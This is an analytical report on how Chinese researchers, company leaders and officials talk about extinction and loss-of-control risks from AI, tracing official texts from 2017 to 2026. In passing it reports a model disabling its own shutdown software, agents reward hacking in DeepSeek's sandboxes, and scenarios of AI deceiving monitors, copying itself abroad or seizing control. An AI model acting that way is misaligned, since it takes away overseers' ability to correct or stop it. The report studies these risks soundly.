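Zhang Ya-Qin's position is clearest from the dialogues he helped found and the statements he signed. His signature on the call to prohibit superintelligence is stronger evidence of his views than his attendance at a conference, because the ban would stop work that large companies openly pursue, and he spent much of his career running research and business at such companies. But joint texts can't show which route to catastrophe he considers most likely, or how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

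Xue mainly studies how countries govern AI. The 2023 paper he wrote with Yao and others uses the word "extinction", but in 2026 he stressed that the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI are "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". A policy scholar can hold this view without believing that AI could cause extinction, because fragmented rules would be a problem even if AI threatened only jobs or privacy. They would be a much worse problem if a single uncontrolled system could harm every country.

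His emphasis is therefore weak evidence of how likely he thinks extinction is. But it makes his argument easier for officials to use, because they can support repairing a patchwork of agreements without accepting a forecast about superintelligence.

### The panel with Bernie Sanders

Zeng and Xue made their 2026 remarks at a public panel that Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, chaired on Capitol Hill. It took place on 29 April, Washington time; Xue's institute dates it 30 April, probably using Beijing time. Wong (2026) reports in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* that Xue and Zeng joined by video link, while Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, and the AI researcher David Krueger sat with Sanders in the room.

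Sanders asked the speakers about the dangers of runaway AI and whether China and the United States could cooperate despite their rivalry. Of the two Chinese speakers, Zeng addressed the technical problem that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, and Xue addressed the political problem that existing agreements don't form an effective system. Neither called for a particular treaty or a pause in these remarks.

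Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, went further in his own article. He proposed a joint committee of officials and outside experts to agree on warning signs in AI models, such as power-seeking and hazardous autonomy. He also wanted the two governments to track dangerous AI agents built by criminals, fanatical groups or rogue states, and to let their universities work together more openly. Wong and other scholars in China besides the four best-known signatories also use the language of existential risk. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, for example, argued in April 2025 for rebuilding trust with the United States to address "the existential risks of AI".

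### The case against talking about extinction

In a sceptical essay on the website of the same Tsinghua centre, CISS, the researcher Dong Ting argues that countries now compete over the definition of AI risk itself. She calls AI "a blank canvas", unlike nuclear weapons, which have a blast yield and produce fallout, or climate change, which has measurable indicators. Nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction whether the greatest danger is unemployment, discrimination, a takeover by superintelligence or something no one has thought of.

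Each country can therefore promote the definition that suits it. Talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley's most advanced systems. In the version Inquirer published as *AI's greatest risk*, Dong adds that this language presents American technology companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. If she is right, a country that adopts these terms also accepts that those companies must have a say in how the danger is controlled.

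Dong's argument explains why a Chinese reader might distrust AI companies that warn of extinction. It doesn't show that the warnings are false, because a company can profit from a correct warning. It also applies poorly to the Chinese signatories, since Yao and Zeng have no evident interest in making OpenAI or Anthropic indispensable. Researchers have found misbehaviour in Chinese models too, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to Silicon Valley.

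Other doubters trust the state to stop a dangerous AI. Doomsday warnings feel remote and distinctly Western to many people in China, according to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). In the article's scenario, Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by cutting the power, blacking out the internet and detaining the people responsible. The Chinese state could do all of this faster than most governments. But the plan works only if officials notice the problem in time and can still reach the system, so it would fail against a model that had deceived its monitors or copied itself to servers abroad. The October tests of DeepSeek's model are also relevant, since they included a model disabling its own shutdown software.

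Another reason for doubt concerns how advanced AI will arrive. Fears of losing control often start from *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems improve AI systems and progress accelerates. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* finds that more and more Chinese scientists see self-improvement as a promising path to AGI, but that they generally don't expect a sudden intelligence explosion in software. They expect machines to learn through contact with the physical world, for example in robots. This view gives grounds to expect more warning, because building robots and running real-world experiments take time. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who wrote the article, suggests that each country's vision reflects what it already has. China is short of advanced chips but strong in manufacturing, while the United States has plenty of chips. If she is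 right, the belief in a slow path may come as much from China's circumstances as from evidence.

Zeng's speech to the Security Council disproves the much stronger claim by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, that nobody in China talks about AI doom. But Huang's claim exaggerates a real mood among many Chinese companies.

### What company leaders have said

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, gave the best-known industry response to the American warnings. On 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei's essay on slowing AI development, reporters in Shanghai asked him about such calls. According to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026), he said that because American developers have far more computing power, they might perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers cannot. He said Chinese companies might therefore have to "speed up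 their pace" until they too encountered those risks.

This is hardly a warning, since Xu allowed that the danger might be real but recommended moving towards it. Huawei's own record of the session softens the remark a little. *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports Xu as saying that Chinese developers who reached that level might come to feel as their American counterparts do. He also called for a balance between development and risk management, and said that people must at least ensure that AI does good and not evil.

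Xu's premise has some independent support. *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) cites Qian's view that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster and closer to the frontier. But Xu's conclusion doesn't follow. If American developers have found serious problems in stronger models, Chinese developers could learn about them from published tests, or ask for access to the evidence, without first building equally dangerous systems. Xu also has an interest in that conclusion. Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment used to train advanced AI, and he said on the same day that it could not make enough to meet demand.

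Very little evidence supports the reputation of Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, for warning about AI. In September 2026 he was one of more than a hundred authors on a technical paper containing the sentence "Agent execution is untrustworthy." *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) presents the sentence as a blunt warning and a sign that Chinese companies are aware of the risks.

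The sentence comes from a narrower context, a list of engineering requirements in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which describes the computing platform on which DeepSeek trains its agents. The platform runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can do little damage, and can keep more than 380,000 sandboxes open at once. In the list, the sentence sits between a point about storing many software environments and one about interrupted training jobs. Huang, Tang and colleagues worry that agents may corrupt files, use up resources or disrupt other work on the same machines.

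Even so, the paper shows that DeepSeek takes precautions with its agents. Its engineers keep the servers that run training code on a separate network from the sandboxes, with a single permitted channel between them. They also look for *reward hacking*, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. Agents with the right authorisation can create their own projects on the platform and grant permissions within them, but only permissions that they have themselves. These are sensible precautions against a small version of what Yao fears. They aren't evidence that Liang expects extinction, and his ambition to build AGI suggests that he doesn't. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, discusses a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors in May 2026 that shows Liang's devotion to that goal.

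Liu Shengyu, one of Liang's employees, gave a more personal warning in a September 2026 blog post that spread widely in China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it. Liu writes the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, and he expected AI to match his work within six months to a year. He said he kept going because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped: "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too."

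Liu's greatest fear is that a few companies will monopolise the most advanced AI while everyone else makes do with weaker versions. He especially distrusts Anthropic, and he wants the best systems to be cheap and open to everyone. The scientists who met in London instead proposed delaying the release of models with dangerous abilities and vetting their users. These measures would protect the public from misuse, but Liu sees them as a step towards monopoly.

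Other company leaders have treated superintelligence as a goal. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) quotes Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, as saying that AGI is a certainty and that artificial superintelligence is the ultimate aim. His remark became public in September 2025, about a month before Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

Wu may not be typical. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as a system "smart enough to do human work" rather than something godlike. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) gives a similar impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. People who expect AGI only to do human work will naturally worry more about unemployment than about extinction.

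The same post reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing red lines, but "fully" self-training leaves little room for the human assistance that the first red line requires.

Martin Chorzempa, an economist whom Thompson interviewed, offers another reason companies that take AGI seriously may sound relaxed about its dangers. He thinks Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers, expecting to reuse the solutions to the hard problems of alignment and security that American laboratories are struggling with. That plan is reasonable if the solutions exist and American companies publish them, but Zeng claims that nobody has them.

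### How representative the signatories are

The signatories are too eminent for their warnings to be dismissed as the work of a fringe. They hold many honours and official posts, most notably Yao's Turing Award. In the debate described here, no comparably distinguished group of Chinese scientists has signed a joint statement calling extinction risk nonsense.

The number of joint statements makes the group look larger than it is, because Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Zeng account for as many as 24 signatures on the eight texts. Three of the four work at Tsinghua, and many of the other signatories come from a few institutions in Beijing and Shanghai. The industry around them is large. Thorbecke cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, describes the people who work on risks from the most advanced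 models as a "smaller" community within the Chinese debate, which is mostly about how to combine political control with rapid adoption.

The signatures can't show what share of Chinese researchers agrees, because nobody knows how many saw the texts and declined to sign. Finding out would take a survey with a broad sample, including junior engineers and people outside the leading universities. It would need separate questions about extinction, loss of control and misuse, because a researcher who expects AI to help criminals write malicious code doesn't necessarily expect it to end humanity.

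Silence is not good evidence of disbelief either. Lee notes that breaking the rules on politically sensitive content could ruin a Chinese developer's business, which is usually a more immediate worry than future catastrophe. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for extreme risks but doesn't publish the results. Liu broke off a sentence in his blog post because he was afraid censors would block it, although he was writing about communism, not extinction.

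The sceptics are not a representative sample either. Xu leads a company that sells AI hardware, Wu runs one that sells AI services, and Dong studies policy. Their views show that public doubt is easy to find among Chinese executives and scholars, but not that most AI researchers share it. Most likely, those who openly warn of extinction are a small minority of unusually senior people, and an unknown number of their colleagues worry about something less than extinction or have kept their opinions to themselves.

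## What leaders' speeches and national plans say

Chinese leaders have not named human extinction as a danger in nine years of Party decisions, national plans and laws on AI. For years they asked for AI to be "controllable" without describing what would happen if it were not, but in 2026 Xi Jinping began to speak of *shikong* (失控), or loss of control, first at a closed session of the Politburo and then in a public speech in Shanghai.

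### From the 2017 plan to the Politburo's study session

The State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. In the plan, the State Council foresaw upheaval in employment, invasions of privacy, strain on law and social ethics, and new problems in international relations. It told officials to set up a system to monitor the technology and give early warning, and to concentrate on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. This long-term concern differs from that of AI safety researchers, who usually mean systems that outgrow human control when they talk about long-term risk.

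Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 promises to keep AI under human control. It also supports using AI to prevent AI risks and holding discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI, according to extracts that MIRI collected. The promise of human control implies that AI could slip out of control, but the initiative does not describe how. It could equally refer to a superintelligence that resists shutdown or a missile system that fires without an order.

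The clause on AI safety in the Central Committee's July 2024 decision is only twelve characters long in Chinese (建立人工智能安全监管制度) and literally means "establish an AI safety supervision system". The official English version refers to systems "to ensure the safety" of AI, which sounds a little more like a promise about results.

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI. At these sessions an outside expert lectures and then Xi speaks. *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025), a reading list for staff and students at Beijing Institute of Technology, includes the official headline among its compulsory items. According to the headline, Xi wanted the country to rely on its own strength, emphasise applications and promote the "healthy and orderly" development of AI. The optional readings include an article by Gao Wen, whose 2021 paper had described a route to superintelligence. The article's title is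 about seizing the historic opportunity of AI.

According to the published summary of his remarks, Xi also described the risks of AI as unlike any China had met before, and told officials to build systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应). Most of the later texts repeat this phrase, but officials have not explained in them what the systems should watch for. To address the scientists' fears, officials might regularly test whether models can copy themselves, issue a warning when one came close, and shut it down. If the concern were fraud or deepfakes, the systems would instead consist of a complaints hotline and takedown orders.

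Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture that day. Three months later he warned in a public talk that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports. He had not spoken publicly on such risks before. The summary of the April session doesn't include what he told the Politburo, so his later talk shows only that the leadership had heard from someone who takes the danger seriously.

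### Plans and a law, 2025 and 2026

The Global AI Governance Action Plan came out at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. An English copy of Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens with "unprecedented opportunities for development, as well as unprecedented risk challenges". The plan has the most detailed safety proposals of all the 2025 texts, including tests whose results other countries would recognise, a system for sharing information about threats, ways to trace misuse, safety guidelines for open-source developers, and more research on interpretability, the study of why a model produces the outputs it does. Several of these would help against the dangers the IDAIS signatories described.

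The plan has modest official standing, however. Concordia AI points out that the conference issued it, not the central government directly, and that the plan does not name a body to carry it out. Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking leader, opened the same conference and argued that humanity should always control AI, but only a summary of his remarks is public.

A month later the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which has much more weight at home. The policy aims to spread AI through the economy, with a target of more than 70 percent adoption for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. A paragraph on safety lists three faults in AI models: nobody can see how they reach their answers, they make things up, and they can discriminate. It also repeats the formula of monitoring, warning and response. These are defects that a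 user might notice in a product today. The State Council wanted officials to deal with them so that people would trust AI enough to adopt it.

In October 2025 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress revised the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. The law is the highest-ranking legal text in the series. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to improving ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article mentions no specific danger, and its wording is too general to settle whether a ministry could use it to stop a dangerous training run.

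In November 2025, the State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control that calls on major powers to be prudent with military AI and to keep weapon systems under human control. A year earlier, Xi had agreed with President Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Human control here means that commanders do not hand decisions to a machine, whereas Yao and Zeng fear a machine that makes decisions nobody gave it. The two risks can overlap, since an AI system that went wrong would do more harm if it had access to weapons.

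The 15th Five-Year Plan (*中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026－2030年）规划纲要*), which the National People's Congress approved in March 2026, sets out the state's strategic intentions and the whole government's priorities until 2030. The Party's October 2025 proposals for the plan listed AI, along with biology, nuclear technology and space, among the new fields where China should strengthen its national security.

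Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reviews all 30 mentions of AI in the plan and finds that AI safety has entered a Five-Year Plan for the first time. This gives the subject higher official priority, because ministries and provinces write their own plans to match. The plan's references to AI safety almost certainly do not mention human extinction. Concordia specialises in such risks and would have put a mention of extinction in its headline, which is instead about AI safety in general.

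### What officials told foreign audiences

Chinese diplomats used blunter language than the planners, and used it earlier. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, addressed the Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. He wanted to stop the technology from becoming "a runaway wild horse" and asked countries to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur". He also wanted humanity to keep the ability "to press the stop button at critical moments". Xi said nothing as direct about AI until three years later.

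At the same meeting, Zhang described people losing the ability to stop a machine, and Zeng Yi warned that extinction might follow.

China accepted stronger wording at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, attended for China, which joined the United States and others in endorsing the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration refers to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or not, and attributes some of the danger to problems of control, when a system does not do what people intended. It is the only text discussed here in which the Chinese government endorsed the word "catastrophic" in connection with AI. But the British hosts led the drafting, and a government can accept a phrase in a negotiated text without wanting to use it at home. The domestic plans and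 decisions that followed did not repeat the word.

Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo's Standing Committee, warned at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that the world would see a "gray rhino" if "reckless competition among countries" continued. A gray rhino is a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He wanted rules, made with the United Nations at the centre, so that AI would be Ali Baba's treasure cave and not Pandora's box.

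MIRI's memo lists this among China's promising signals. However, Ding was complaining about states, and he did not describe a machine doing anything. In Washington the following year, Xue Lan said something similar about weak agreements. The complaint also suits a government that wants foreign countries to stop restricting its access to technology.

### Xi's words change in 2026

On 30 January 2026 the Politburo held another study session, on "future industries". According to the official summary, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi asked officials to balance development with security and to "guard against related risks" (防范相关风险). The summary contains nothing on loss of control.

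About four months later the Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* published the full speech, Xi's *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (2026). In it, Xi told the Politburo to prepare in advance for "new types of risk" such as technology going out of control (技术失控), breakdowns in ethics and misuse of data. The summary's editors had replaced this list with "related risks".

Most of what the Politburo says about AI reaches the public only in summaries of this kind, so official silence about a topic is unreliable evidence that it was not discussed. If the full speech had stayed unpublished, researchers would have concluded that loss of control did not come up.

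Still, the phrase "technology going out of control" was a small part of a speech about growth. Xi's *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026), read in English translation, is mostly about innovation, companies, finance and talent. The industries he named were quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines) and 6G, so the phrase could apply to an engineered microbe as easily as to a robot.

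Xi spoke about AI specifically on 8 July, in a speech to about 4,300 scientists and officials in the Great Hall of the People (full text in Hubei Daily, 2026). In the last of his six points, he said that AI and other frontier technologies were developing and spreading faster, and that their "double-edged sword" effect was "increasingly apparent" (日益显现). He again called for risk assessment, early warning and emergency response.

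The English report from Xinhua, the state news agency, *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), leaves out the warning about a double-edged sword but includes the requests that followed it. The consultancy Trivium China thought the phrase important. Its *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes a shift in Xi's tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". The Chinese wording supports that reading, since an effect that is increasingly apparent has already begun. But Xi gave no example of the harm he had in mind, and AI was still first on his list of frontier fields for major national projects.

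Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, had already called AI a double-edged sword in July 2025, when he warned that it could help people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. He also gave the lecture at the Politburo's January session. Xi may have taken the phrase from Yu, but it is so common in Chinese that he could easily have used it independently.

A week after the speech, *Qiushi* published a commentary, *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever remain a tool of humans"), that quoted the speech's line about the double-edged sword and explained what the danger might be (Wen, 2026). The author, writing under the pen name Wen Ping, worries that people will stop judging for themselves and submit to an algorithm's answer, and that work will shrink to labelling data for machines. Wen sees a deeper danger that AI will decide who gets information, resources and opportunities while ordinary people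 can neither understand nor question it, which would reduce them to "data nodes".

Wen Ping insists that such fears are unlike those of the man in the Chinese proverb who worried needlessly that the sky would fall. In Wen Ping's scenario, people give up control through habit and deference but remain alive, whereas Zeng fears a superintelligence that has no reason to protect them. The proposed remedies also differ. Ethics reviews, legal accountability and public education might well preserve human judgement, but they would do little against a model that deceives its testers.

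### The Shanghai speech

On 17 July 2026, two days after the commentary, Xi opened the World AI Conference in person for the first time. His speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), is the most important official text on AI danger so far, because the top leader gave it in public and the government released it in full in both languages.

Xi began with four questions, which he called *shidai zhi wen* (时代之问), the questions of the times:

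- When machines begin to think, how should humans get along with them?
- When algorithms take part in decisions, how can security be ensured?
- When technology challenges ethics, how can governance keep up?
- When the divide keeps widening, how can everyone benefit?

The cyberspace regulator's Framework 3.0 cites these "questions of the times" two months later. The English phrase comes from Xinhua's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026). The first question comes closest to the scientists' subject because it presupposes that machines may think. But Xi asked how humans will live with them, which presupposes that humans will survive.

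Xue Lan said on a state television programme the next day that the four questions were exactly what researchers around the world needed to work on together, according to Fudan University. A government adviser could hardly have said anything else on that programme, so it is hard to tell from the remark whether Xue found the speech strong enough.

Xi discussed danger mainly in the second of his four proposals, which asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险) of AI. Inherent risks arise inside the technology, as when a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Secondary risks follow from its use and might include fraud or lost jobs. He wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, protection against abuse and malicious use, and AI that is "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). In the same paragraph, he objected to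 countries that stretch national security to cover AI, an obvious reference to American restrictions.

Near the end, Xi named the danger directly, saying that with "AI advancing at a staggering speed", countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the official English translation. The Chinese sentence links the measures more closely to the speed of AI development. Translated more literally, it says that the faster AI develops, the more promptly people must improve the measures for preventing loss of control (防范失控的措施越要及时完善).

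Xi was therefore asking for safeguards to keep pace with the technology, not for the technology to wait until safeguards were ready, as it would under the proposed prohibition on superintelligence. He made the same point by comparing AI to a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that runs a thousand *li* in a day, and saying that China wants it to run both fast and steadily. Zhang Jun had used the image of a runaway horse to warn the Security Council, while Xi's comparison presents speed as desirable.

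In two other places, the English translation makes Xi sound more focused on safety than the Chinese does. In the translation, China puts "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", but in Chinese Xi gave equal weight to development and *anquan*, which means both safety and security (发展和安全并重). Xi also repeated the old goal of AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. The translators wrote "safe, secure and controllable", using both meanings of *anquan* and dropping "reliable". Neither change is dishonest, but a count of safety words in the English version will be too high.

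The specialists who commented on the conference in DigiChina's *Forum* agreed that the speech mattered but differed over what it meant. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called it Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She thought the reference to "inherent" risks might reflect worry about flaws in the design of models. But she thought it unclear whether China's leaders share foreign safety researchers' concern about systems that pursue their own goals.

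Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group observed that Xi made safety prominent here, whereas leaders used to leave it to the end of their speeches or mention it only out of duty. The previous week's remarks support her, since safety was still the last of six points on 8 July. Lu thought the progress of Chinese models was a likely reason for the shift, because a country near the frontier needs to show foreign audiences that it understands their fears. She left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic.

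Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing. Writers generally use the term for anything short of control, so its meaning depends on how much control they expect. Xi's speech does not clarify the term.

The concrete promises at the end of Xi's speech are a better guide to priorities. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, new centres for AI applications with six regional groupings, and an AI system for weather warnings in 30 countries. He also celebrated the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai, mainly as a way to meet the needs of poorer countries. He announced no money, institution or deadline for preventing loss of control.

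Officials have since returned to more familiar dangers. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) mentions that Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research on a broader AI law. In September Sun Lei, the deputy ambassador to the UN, urged caution with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. Chen's article is about *anquan* in its older sense of protecting China from foreign attack.

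### The official wording side by side

The table lists the most extreme danger from AI that each text mentions. "None" means the text does not mention extinction, existential risk, catastrophe or loss of control.

| Text | Date | Rank | Most extreme danger named | Closest wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan | July 2017 | State Council plan | None | AI should be safe, reliable and controllable |
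| Zhang Jun at the Security Council | July 2023 | Ambassador's speech | Loss of control | "Risks beyond human control" |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | October 2023 | Initiative of the top leader | None | AI always under human control |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Non-binding international text | Catastrophe; also loss of control | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Third Plenum decision | July 2024 | Central Committee decision | None | A system for AI safety supervision |
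| Ding Xuexiang at Davos | January 2025 | Vice-premier's speech | None | A "gray rhino" |
| Politburo study session on AI | April 2025 | Xi's speech, in summary | None | Monitoring, warning and response |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | July 2025 | Conference document | None | "Unprecedented risk challenges" |
| "AI Plus" policy | August 2025 | State Council policy | None | Opaque models, false answers, discrimination |
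| Revised Cybersecurity Law | October 2025 | Law | None | Risk monitoring and safety supervision |
| Arms control white paper | November 2025 | State Council white paper | None from AI itself | Human control of weapon systems |
| Speech on future industries | January 2026 | Xi's speech to the Politburo | Loss of control, of technology in general | 技术失控 |
| 15th Five-Year Plan | March 2026 | National plan approved by the legislature | Probably none | AI safety, for the first time in such a plan |
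| Speech to scientists | 8 July 2026 | Xi's speech | None | A "double-edged sword" |
| Speech at WAIC | 17 July 2026 | Xi's speech | Loss of control | "Forestall loss of control" |

### Where silence is the right word

These texts mention neither extinction nor existential risk, although Yao and Xue have used such language in public for years without losing their positions. The omission is unlikely to be an accident of translation, because *shengcun fengxian* (existential risk) is an ordinary Chinese phrase that the drafters could have used.

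A Chinese ambassador raised the danger of losing control of AI at the United Nations in 2023, which already made it doubtful that Beijing was ignoring the subject. That claim has been wrong since Xi raised the danger in his Shanghai speech, and commentators who still make it are relying on older plans. Xi did not describe how control might be lost or what would follow, so commentators are also wrong to cite the speech as proof that he fears extinction.

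An omission from a law or plan is better evidence of the government's priorities than an omission from a summary of a Politburo meeting, because laws and plans contain instructions for ministries and the government publishes them in full. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy, for example, sets numerical adoption targets and lists three faults of AI models. It does not list the danger that people might be unable to stop a model, although the cyberspace regulator's technical committee had described that danger in detail eleven months earlier.

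## The cyberspace regulator's three safety frameworks, 2024 to 2026

The technical committee, TC260, writes China's cybersecurity standards. It has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, and each version has given more space to the danger of losing control of AI. Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. Of the official texts discussed so far, it comes closest to describing what the scientists fear, but no company or ministry is obliged to follow it.

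### Who writes the Framework, and for whom

The cyberspace regulator, the CAC, guides the work and TC260 issues the frameworks, but many other organisations help draft them. For version 2.0, China's computer emergency response centre brought in research institutes and companies, according to the CAC announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that the acknowledgments name Alibaba and Huawei, along with leading laboratories and universities. The release notice for version 3.0, in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own centre for data and technology support first among the drafters.

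A text with this many authors is a compromise. A passage about AI escaping human control has to be acceptable to the regulator's staff, and probably to some of the companies that build the systems. It is therefore better evidence of official thinking than a professor's speech, although individual drafters may believe more or less than it states.

The frameworks are partly meant for foreign readers. TC260 publishes each version in Chinese and English and presents the series as a way of carrying out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. But Sheehan and Singer concluded that 2.0 was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. The CAC released 2.0 during China's annual cybersecurity week, not at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, where Chinese diplomats promoted a different AI initiative. TC260 released 3.0 at the same domestic event, in Jinan. The audience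 matters for the question of the gap because a warning to Chinese engineers is more likely to reflect real concern than one written for foreigners, which could be mere diplomacy.

The Framework has no legal force. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a specialist in AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may use when supervising companies, and expects companies that follow it to win more trust from users. If an inspector found that a company's AI agent could give itself new permissions, the inspector could not fine the company for departing from the Framework, but could ask why it ignored a danger that the regulator's own committee had described.

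Parts of the Framework can also quickly become standards. Four months after 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the technical standards needed to implement it. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Ten days after releasing 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. Geopolitechs sees this as the approach the CAC has preferred since it issued its generative AI rules, holding back from new binding rules and keeping its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

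### Inherent, application and derivative risks

TC260 now sorts the dangers of AI into three classes, which TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) defines by where the trouble starts.

*Inherent risks* (内生) come from defects in the technology's own models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. Examples include a model that invents facts and a model whose training data an attacker has tampered with.

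*Application risks* arise when people use AI, whether carelessly or maliciously. A criminal might instruct a model to break into a company's network, or a surgical robot might misread its sensor data and injure a patient.

*Derivative risks* (衍生) are the effects of AI on society, the environment, culture and ethics. They include job losses and the gravest danger in the Framework, that AI might escape human control (脱离人类控制).

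The third class, derivative risks, is newer than the other two. The 2024 text has only inherent and application risks, and Wen dates the attention to derivative risks from version 2.0, although Geopolitechs describes all three classes as features of 1.0. In the official English table of contents of 3.0, the translators call this class "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another. In Shanghai, Xi spoke of "inherent and secondary risks", which are the names of two of the classes, so the phrase may refer to TC260's whole list of risks and not to runaway AI in particular.

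Version 2.0 listed nearly thirty risks of very different kinds, and Sheehan and Singer thought it unclear how the Party ranked them. Versions 1.0 and 3.0 both include, under inherent risks, the danger that "certain countries" will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. American trade policy thus appears in the same class as models that deceive their testers. Both are threats to *anquan*, but a remedy for one would not address the other.

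### One sentence in version 1.0

The first version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* of 9 September 2024, has a single sentence on AI escaping human control, under the heading "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". In the official English text, that sentence describes AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and ends up "attempting to seize control from humans".

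The official English translation makes the Chinese authorities sound slightly more alarmed than the Chinese text does. Reuters, which evidently translated from the Chinese, wrote in an article carried by The Straits Times that such a development "could not be ruled out" and that the AI would compete with humans for control. The official translators wrote that "there is a risk" and described the AI as attempting to seize control.

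The mention of self-awareness, which appears in both languages, makes TC260's scenario sound more remote than it needs to. A program can copy itself to another computer without being self-aware, as computer viruses do. The scientists who had met in Beijing six months earlier to draw up their red lines also listed replication and power seeking, but they did not make either depend on self-awareness.

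The sentence's position supports the same reading. It comes last in the list of risks, and the drafters classed it as an ethical problem, after discrimination and upheaval in the "traditional social order". Elsewhere in the document, they used "loss of control" for a much more ordinary problem, a fault in an AI system used for driving or medical diagnosis, and listed it alongside interruptions and poor performance.

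Tsinghua CISS separates these two senses in its glossary. In the first, a thing fails to work according to the rules or to people's wishes, and in the second, people lose the ability to operate and manage it. A delivery robot that swerves into a wall is out of control in the first sense, but its owner can still switch it off. Only the second sense bears directly on extinction.

TC260 proposed two technical measures for ethical risks, which include AI taking control. Developers should filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, and AI in key sectors should have "high-efficient emergency management and control measures". Preventing discrimination has nothing to do with an AI that copies itself. Emergency controls might help, but the drafters did not describe them or say what should trigger them. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China noted soon afterwards that the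 technical measures "largely lack provisions" aimed at the risks of the most advanced AI.

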